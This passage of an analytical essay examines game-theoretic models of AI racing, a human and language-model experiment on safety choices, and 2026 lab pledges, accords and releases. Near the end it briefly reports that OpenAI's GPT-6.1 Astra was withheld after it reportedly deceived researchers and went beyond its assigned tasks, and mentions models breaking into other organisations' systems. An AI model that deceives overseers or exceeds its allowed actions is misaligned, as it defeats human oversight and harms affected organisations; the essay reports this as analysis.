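All of these models treat safety progress as given. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at *g* whether the firms race or pause. But AI companies do much of the safety research themselves, and slowing down could speed up or slow down that research. In the worked example with a constant hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 0.345 at any *g*. If pacing freed staff and chips for safety and raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.7, its value would rise from 0.400 to 0.435. If pacing instead cut *g* below 0.1, because safety researchers needed new frontier models to study, it would be worth less than racing. Choi and colleagues call investment in safety an important extension of their model.

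Pacing along the threshold also requires both firms to know where it is, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that they can see it. If Alder thought the threshold was lower than Birch did, Alder could mistake Birch's honest attempt to pace for the start of a race. Under the threat described above, Alder would then race forever.

A second limitation is that each model has only two players. Suppose Alder and Birch are pacing and a third developer, Cedar, catches up and refuses to slow down. Cedar then sets the frontier, and restraint by the other two no longer keeps anyone safe. Some results extend to any number of firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit on how far the frontier goes does so when firms immediately see each other stop, and Tan argues that the harm from a disaster still drops out of the calculation. The results on pacing, hidden progress and trust cover only two firms, while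 at least four large companies compete at the frontier.

Finally, when a race has several equilibria, a modeller can make it look more or less hopeful by choosing which one to report. In most of their general analysis, Choi and colleagues select the equilibrium that is better for both firms, mainly for brevity. In the example where the first mover keeps 70% of the market, this rule would select testing, even though both firms deploying immediately is also an equilibrium. They acknowledge that early deployment becomes possible in many more cases without the rule.

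Tan's model has the opposite problem. If the players in his example decided only once, with *V* at 25 and each equally likely to be first when both deploy, each would do best to match its rival's choice. The suicide region would then be a trust problem with two equilibria, a good one in which both hold back and a bad one in which both deploy. His comparison of payoffs at one moment doesn't show whether the good equilibrium survives when the players can act at any time, because that depends on how *V* and safety change.

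## Testing the models on human and AI players

When a race has two equilibria, the mathematics doesn't show which one real players would reach, or whether they would reach either. One way to find out is to have people play the race for money. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Both later worked with a larger team that had language models play the same game.

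### The evolutionary model behind the experiment

The game grew out of a model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which each player follows a fixed strategy instead of working out a best reply. Players sometimes compare their payoff with another player's, and the better the other player is doing, the more likely they are to copy its strategy. Strategies with high payoffs therefore tend to spread.

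The model has 100 virtual developers. Each is always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, meaning it starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast and save the cost of safety, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings.

Suppose the prize is close, is worth far more than any other income, and *s* is 1.5. Two unsafe developers finish in two thirds of the time that two safe ones need, so they earn 1.5(1 − *p*) times as much per round. Both do better by being unsafe if *p* is below 33%. But an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from a safe one, so unsafe behaviour spreads through the population until *p* reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the developers would earn more if all were safe, but imitation makes them unsafe. When the prize is close, Han and colleagues see a need to regulate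 only in this range. The range grows when more than two developers compete in each race, because at least one is then more likely to be unsafe and win.

If the prize is a long way off, income from each round matters more, and safe strategies spread more easily. The chance of being caught is then the main restraint on unsafe developers. In some of these cases, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging developers to take risks. However, their measure of social welfare is the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to users and the public.

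### The rules of the experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han paired participants anonymously and asked each to play a company in a technological race. The instructions did not mention AI. In every round, each player chose between a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose the safe move and 2 if both chose the unsafe move. If only one chose the unsafe move, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

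The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it had a 20% chance of ending, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player who had advanced further won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each.

The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60%, a player who won after making six unsafe moves out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything.

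The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform, between June 2024 and July 2025, and 340 completed the experiment. Their average age was about 28, and 44% were South African. Participants received £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5, with 100 units worth £2.

### What the theory predicts

If each player always makes the same choice, the expected payoffs in units are as follows.

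| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Both unsafe |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Both safe or both unsafe |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Both safe or both unsafe |

In general, if the maximum risk is below about 51.5%, the only equilibrium is mutual unsafe play. Between about 51.5% and 92.1%, mutual safe play and mutual unsafe play are both equilibria, and the players face a trust problem. Above that range, the only equilibrium is mutual safe play.

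The 60% and 90% treatments have the same equilibria but differ in how much trust a player needs. At 60%, being safe is the better choice only if the rival has at least a 68% chance of being safe, whereas at 90% a 3% chance is enough. One would therefore expect people to be much safer at 90%.

Players can also change their moves during the race. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who is unsafe once and safe afterwards beats an always-safe rival by half a step. The risk of a setback is only 10%, so this player expects about 99 units instead of 59. Always being safe is therefore no longer an equilibrium. *Falling Behind* adds two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With these added, the only equilibria at maximum risks of 10% and 60% are unsafe. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and copy each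 other, so neither ever makes an unsafe move. For the evolutionary version of this game, *Humans Are More Diverse* predicts that when successful strategies spread reliably, 99% of moves will be unsafe at 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%.

### What people did

From the second round on, 64% of participants' moves were unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% were unsafe at both 60% and 90%. The large drop that the theory predicts between 60% and 90% did not appear. This comparison was one of two that the researchers had registered before collecting the data. The other tested whether people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, predicted their moves, and found that they did not.

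Participants made unsafe moves less often at 60% and 90% than at 10%, as predicted, but the evidence for this difference is weak. The researchers added the 10% treatment later, after seeing that early participants did not behave as the original model predicted. In that treatment, 69% of participants were South African, compared with 23% at 60%. The difference in unsafe moves is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in a regression that controls for nationality and other characteristics and accounts for partners' influence on each other.

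The other findings come from exploratory analyses. The clearest is that people tended to match their rivals. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe move were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. This fits the copying strategies, which people also often use in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. But the pattern could also arise if some pairs were more unsafe than others throughout. The pre-registered analysis allows for such differences between pairs and looks at players who had just made a safe move. In that analysis, the association between the rival's last move and the player's next one was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance.

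Participants who started with an unsafe move tended to make more unsafe moves later. The original model had no strategy that started unsafe and then responded to the rival, so the researchers added one after seeing the data. The added strategy's success in explaining early moves is therefore not an independent test.

The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is less certain than the title suggests. After rounds in which both players had been safe, those further ahead were less likely to make an unsafe move, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler regression that ignores how the effect of position depends on the last moves, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe, though not significantly so. Cause and effect are hard to separate because unsafe moves also put players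 ahead.

None of the four strategies depends on a player's position, so the evolutionary model doesn't predict an effect of lagging, but the payoffs give a reason to expect one. A player who is sure to lose can't suffer a setback and earns 1.4 units more in every round by being unsafe, whatever the rival does. A player with a secure lead should be safe to protect the prize. Participants could therefore have become less safe when behind even if they had no fear of falling behind. Unlike a losing player in the game, a real company in second place can suffer a setback, because its products can also fail.

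The evolutionary model fits the data best when imitation is very noisy. At the best-fitting noise level, a player who meets somebody earning 50 units more copies that person's strategy 62% of the time, compared with 50% if payoffs made no difference. The researchers fixed one parameter and fitted another to match three rates, so the match only weakly supports the model.

### Language models in the same race

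*Humans Are More Diverse* had seven language models play against copies of themselves. For each model, the researchers compared 60 players' histories with those of 340 people. This table gives the share of unsafe moves for the five models with published rates at each risk level. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Players | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
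| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two were Claude Sonnet 5, which was unsafe in 22% of its moves over the first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5, which was unsafe in 33%. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost all the time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average implies that it was also nearly always safe at the 60% risk level. This pattern matches the equilibrium with the higher payoff at each risk level in the table of constant strategies. Playing a copy of itself may have made that equilibrium easier to reach, since both players had the same tendencies.

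GPT-5.4 nano's average was close to people's, but similar averages can come from different behaviour. The best predictor of the next move was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, but the gap in the race for GPT-5 nano. Individual people also differed much more from one another than copies of most models did. The researchers sorted the histories into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people, whereas 95% of GPT-5 nano's histories fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. A simulation that used copies of one model to represent an industry could therefore miss most of the variety in human play.

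The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk, rather than avoided it, raised its share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. For people, measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference. The two results are not directly comparable, because an instruction can change behaviour, while a personality measure is only used to predict it.

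It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its share of unsafe moves ranged from zero to about 33% depending on the story used to describe the same rules. These results are weak evidence about stronger models such as Claude Opus 5, but a model's choices are hard to interpret as strategy without a similar test of that model.

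### More than two companies

The researchers also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two GPT models.

| Model | Three companies | Four | Five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as companies joined, although Han and colleagues' theory predicts more unsafe behaviour in larger races. GPT-5.4 nano's rate was much higher than the roughly 55% it had with two companies, but the researchers did not run a matching two-player version. With more companies, the prompts were longer and the payoffs were different. All the companies share 4 units a round, and each safe company gives up 1. If every company is safe, each gains 1 unit a round in a race of two but loses 0.2 in a race of five.

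With no instruction about risk, GPT-5 nano made unsafe moves 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. With an instruction to like risk, it made unsafe moves more often when leading than when last. The researchers suggest that players who had already made many unsafe moves were more likely to be in the lead, the same difficulty as in the human data.

### Simulation games

Tabletop exercises give participants much more freedom than games with only two moves. In Intelligence Rising, participants play states such as the United States and China, and AI developers such as Alphabet and Baidu. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) use the game to study how AI races might unfold.

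RAND has run exercises in which participants advise the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its usual processes. This agrees with the two-by-two models, in which a larger gain from being first makes racing more attractive. But participants formed their own views about AGI, so those who already favoured an aggressive policy may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage.

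Exercises like these can reveal options that a modeller has left out, such as a government changing its own procedures. They are less useful for measuring how often players race, because facilitators and participants can change many things at once.

### What these players can show about companies

In the human experiment, an unsafe move was worth about 3 pence more than a safe one, and the prize was £2. Players who suffered a setback lost their race earnings but kept their payment for taking part. A company's managers might be more careful when its survival is at stake, or take more risks for a prize worth billions. The experiment did not vary the stakes, so it gives no evidence on which is more likely.

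Companies can also hire specialists and spend months on a decision that participants had two minutes to make, so they might well respond to the difference between a 60% and a 90% risk even though participants did not. But participants saw their exact risk in every round, while AI developers have to act on rough and disputed estimates.

Participants were anonymous, which removed several reasons for restraint. They couldn't talk, sign an agreement or build a reputation lasting beyond the race, and they had no customers, employees or regulators. The share of unsafe moves is therefore a poor predictor of how often companies would cut corners on safety. The tendency to match a rival is more likely to carry over to companies, since it also appears in other repeated games. However, AI companies often can't see each other's safety work as clearly as participants saw each other's moves.

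Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. Having some participants develop the technology alone would allow a direct comparison. Another useful change would be to make a winner's setback wipe out the loser's earnings too. Staying behind would then no longer protect a player, and the experiment would be closer to the models in which a disaster harms everyone.

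## Comparing the models with what developers do

Nobody can run a controlled experiment on frontier developers, but their conduct can still be evidence for or against a model. Using that evidence requires a rival model that predicts different conduct, because almost anything can seem to confirm a model considered alone. Racing, for example, fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust problem. A lab's conduct is more informative when it has good reason to expect restraint from the others, since it would still race in a prisoner's dilemma but hold back in a trust problem.

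### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Companies sometimes write down how they would respond to a careless rival. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, tell the public, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also keep stronger safeguards than the rival.

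Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. If a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In a February 2026 revision, Anthropic separated the measures it would take regardless of what others did from those it recommended for the whole industry.

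The tenants in the flammable house reasoned similarly that once one of them lights candles, the other adds little danger by doing the same. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would want weaker safeguards whatever its rivals did, and a company for which restraint was dominant would never weaken them. The clauses therefore fit a trust problem best. They are weak evidence, though, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma could also promise to be careful as long as others are. It would be more informative if a company weakened its safeguards while its rivals kept theirs, since that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma.

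### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wanted Washington to back international work on ways of pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

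John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Establishing common knowledge could move the players in a trust problem from the bad equilibrium to the good one, though it would achieve nothing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

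On September 12, Amodei published an essay arguing that the labs must improve their models more slowly. According to Berkowitz, rival lab heads Elon Musk (SpaceXAI), Sam Altman (OpenAI) and Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) endorsed it within nine hours. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists the three steps Amodei proposed. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to include authoritarian countries.

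The labs didn't need an agreement to take the first step, admitting evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Amodei as "unilaterally committing" Anthropic to it, with offices, badges and company laptops for the evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. The labs were thus willing to become more transparent on their own but left slower development to a joint agreement, as one would expect in a trust problem. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma might also admit evaluators, because doing so is good publicity and a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

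Amodei also argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. That holds under a win rule where luck matters or small leads rarely decide the outcome, but not under one where the first to arrive takes everything. President Trump described the race with China as the second kind on September 29, when he told reporters there would be a winner and a loser and no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

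Trump also explained why he didn't want to cooperate much with China: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" Stafford and Trager's model predicts this attitude in a leader that is far ahead and has little to fear from the laggard. Roussel and colleagues' model seems to predict the opposite, since their front-runner is readier to pause than the laggard. But their front-runner also races if it thinks a catastrophe would do it little harm, so the remark would conflict with their model only if Trump thinks a catastrophe would seriously harm the US.

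### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
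- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text allows for these steps to become law later, but it does not limit the speed of development.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026)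 in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

The accord has no penalties, but it could still be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace themselves without penalties if each soon sees what the other is doing. But the accord's auditors report to the board of the company they audit, so Google learns nothing from them about Anthropic's progress. The regular meetings could provide this information if the companies are willing to discuss more than standards.

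### Releases and rankings since the accord

Gan predicted that the accord would not slow the race. If the labs had begun to pace themselves, one would expect the leaders to hold back while others caught up, and the lead to change hands less often.

| 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Early September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| September 28 | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
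| October 12 | Meta introduces Muse Wonder, its most capable model line |
| October 28 | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, open only to selected users, takes first place on Artificial Analysis' index |
| November 18 | Google's Gemini 4 Neon enters third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra |

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported the last two events in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, starting around the time of the accord. First place passed from Google to Anthropic within three weeks. This looks like racing and agrees with Gan's prediction.

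But two months of releases are a poor test. Developers probably started work on many of these models before September, so a slowdown might not have shown up yet. A lab could also release models more often while improving each one less.

Companies also don't fully control their release dates. In June, Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). In August, the White House agreed with selected companies on a framework for vetting models but declined to publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that Trump now controls releases through the equivalent of a licensing system. If so, a late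 release may reflect the government's caution, and a burst of releases may only mean that several reviews ended at the same time.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer holding back alone. OpenAI confirmed that it did so on safety grounds (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, but that it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. The next day, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model".

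Tsoy's model of safety investment can explain this decision, because a company that expects to pay for its product's accidents has a selfish reason to withhold a bad one. A prisoner's dilemma in which the only choice is to race or hold back can't explain it. If the motive was pacing, the company would leave a gap, whereas if it was only quality control, the company would replace the faulty product as soon as possible. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second in the rankings by mid-November, which favours quality control, although OpenAI may have used the extra weeks to make the new model safer.

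### What outsiders can't see

Rankings also cover only models that companies let others test. A ranking of released models would have missed GPT-6.1 Astra, which Gangwar describes as a likely major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help.

A lab that appears to be pacing may therefore only be keeping its best models to itself. The evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised to admit could tell the difference, because they would have much the same access as employees. But rivals would learn which it was only if the evaluators could publish their findings.

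Detection lags help determine whether rivals can sustain pacing, but a lab might still refuse to let evaluators publish. It would have a respectable reason, because in Ding's model information about one lab's progress can lead another to hurry. But a lab that wanted to hide its lead for commercial reasons could give the same explanation.

Regular published estimates of how fast each lab's internal models are improving would be much better evidence of pacing than longer gaps between releases.

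### Competition over the rules

Developers also compete over the rules that will govern them, partly by spending on elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also backed Leading the Future, a group of political committees that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who prefer light national rules to separate state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more transparency and stronger safeguards.

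If spending in a typical race had the same ratio as these last two amounts, the lottery rule would give the better-funded side a 5/6 chance of winning. Suppose its candidates won four of five races. That result has a probability of 40% under the lottery rule and 16% if money makes no difference, so it would favour the lottery rule by a factor of only 2.6. That factor overstates the evidence, because donors often choose candidates who were likely to win anyway.

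In federal policy, the side that wants light rules has got most of what it wanted so far. The accord is voluntary, Trump opposes new safety laws, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse. That side also appears to have had more money. But Trump was already close to its position, so he might have made the same decisions without any donations. To tell whether the money mattered, one would need a case in which the decision-maker's own views opposed the better-funded side.

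The same problem affects testing Hirsch's model on this outcome. In that model, the more extreme side is the one further from the decision-maker, here the people who want strict limits. They lost, although the model predicts that the more extreme side wins more often if both sides have the same costs. However, their costs may have been higher, and the model covers investments in the quality of a draft rule, whereas campaign donations influence who the decision-maker is, which Hirsch takes as given.

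The proposals are closer to what he models. In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Senator Bernie Sanders had gone further by pushing for a pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

| Proposal | Who would set the standards | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | The companies, at regular meetings | None, though laws may follow |
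| Amodei's essay | Leading labs with help from democratic governments, then possibly a global body | Voluntary evaluators first, then regulation and treaties |
| Microsoft | Governments, building on industry practice | Mandatory testing at the frontier |
| Sanders | Congress | A pause and a ban |

These proposals differ in strictness, but nobody can yet say which is best made. Microsoft's paper is much more detailed than the accord, which takes up about a page. In Hirsch's model, the extra work behind that detail should help a proposal that is further from what the decision-maker wants. If Trump or Congress adopted mandatory testing much as Microsoft proposes, that would be slight evidence for the model, unless another disaster or a change in public opinion had made them want stricter rules anyway. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans already thought slowing AI development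 would be good.

### Why would a lab ask for limits?

People have read the labs' calls for common limits in at least four ways, which lead to different predictions.

| Reading | What the lab would do if it were sure that the others would slow down | Rules it would support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust problem | Slow down too | Rules that let labs see each other's progress |
| Gain from binding everyone | Keep racing unless a rule stopped it | Enforceable limits on every lab |
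| Protecting profits | Whatever earned the most | Rules that cost newcomers more than incumbents |
| Sincere concern | Slow down too, and perhaps even alone | Rules that reduce the danger, even at its own expense |

In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down "without some assurance that the other would not take advantage". Assurance alone would be enough in a trust problem, but in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, only an enforceable rule, like the one Bueno de Mesquita thinks firms may want, would stop a lab from racing.

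The events since September count slightly against the trust reading, because four leaders publicly endorsed a slower pace and no slowdown is visible. But a public endorsement is weak assurance, and in the earlier example with a 20% risk of disaster, each developer had to be 80% sure the other would hold back before doing so itself. The labs also have to consider China. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, and nobody in China had made a similar promise.

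David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, suspects the third motive. Berkowitz reports that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and wrote that a refusal would show they were making "just another bid for regulatory capture". But a refusal wouldn't show this, because a lab in a trust problem or a prisoner's dilemma would also refuse to slow down alone.

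Incumbents can nevertheless profit from regulation. In the earlier pricing example, Alder earned $22.7 million from its frontier model and Birch earned $4.1 million from a basic one. Suppose a new law requires every developer to pay $5 million for audits. Birch would lose money, so it leaves the market. Alder raises its price from $57 to $100 and earns $35 million after paying for audits, while the share of customers with any model falls from 86% to 50%. If the law covered only frontier models, Alder alone would have to pay for audits.

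A proposal's scope is therefore better evidence of this motive than a refusal to slow down unilaterally. The accord and Microsoft's plan both apply to frontier models, which counts against the motive, although a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would still face the cost. The private vetting framework seems to give more reason for suspicion. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy about it. Large companies had seen and agreed to terms that their smaller competitors couldn't read.

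Only a sacrifice by a lab is evidence that its concern about safety is sincere. AI stocks fell after the September calls, and Altman delayed OpenAI's stock market listing, saying that the company had too much safety work to do. But Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it may have lost little by the delay. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company some months before its models broke into other organisations' systems. The executives' concern may have become sincere since then, or it may give way when a deadline is close.

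A lab's place in the race affects how much its support for a slowdown reveals. A common speed limit that slowed every lab equally would preserve the current ranking, so a leader such as Anthropic could favour it for selfish reasons. Musk's endorsement is more surprising, since he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown and SpaceXAI had no model in Artificial Analysis' top three in November. But a company that is behind gains if only the leaders slow down, and Musk's endorsement didn't commit SpaceXAI to any particular speed.
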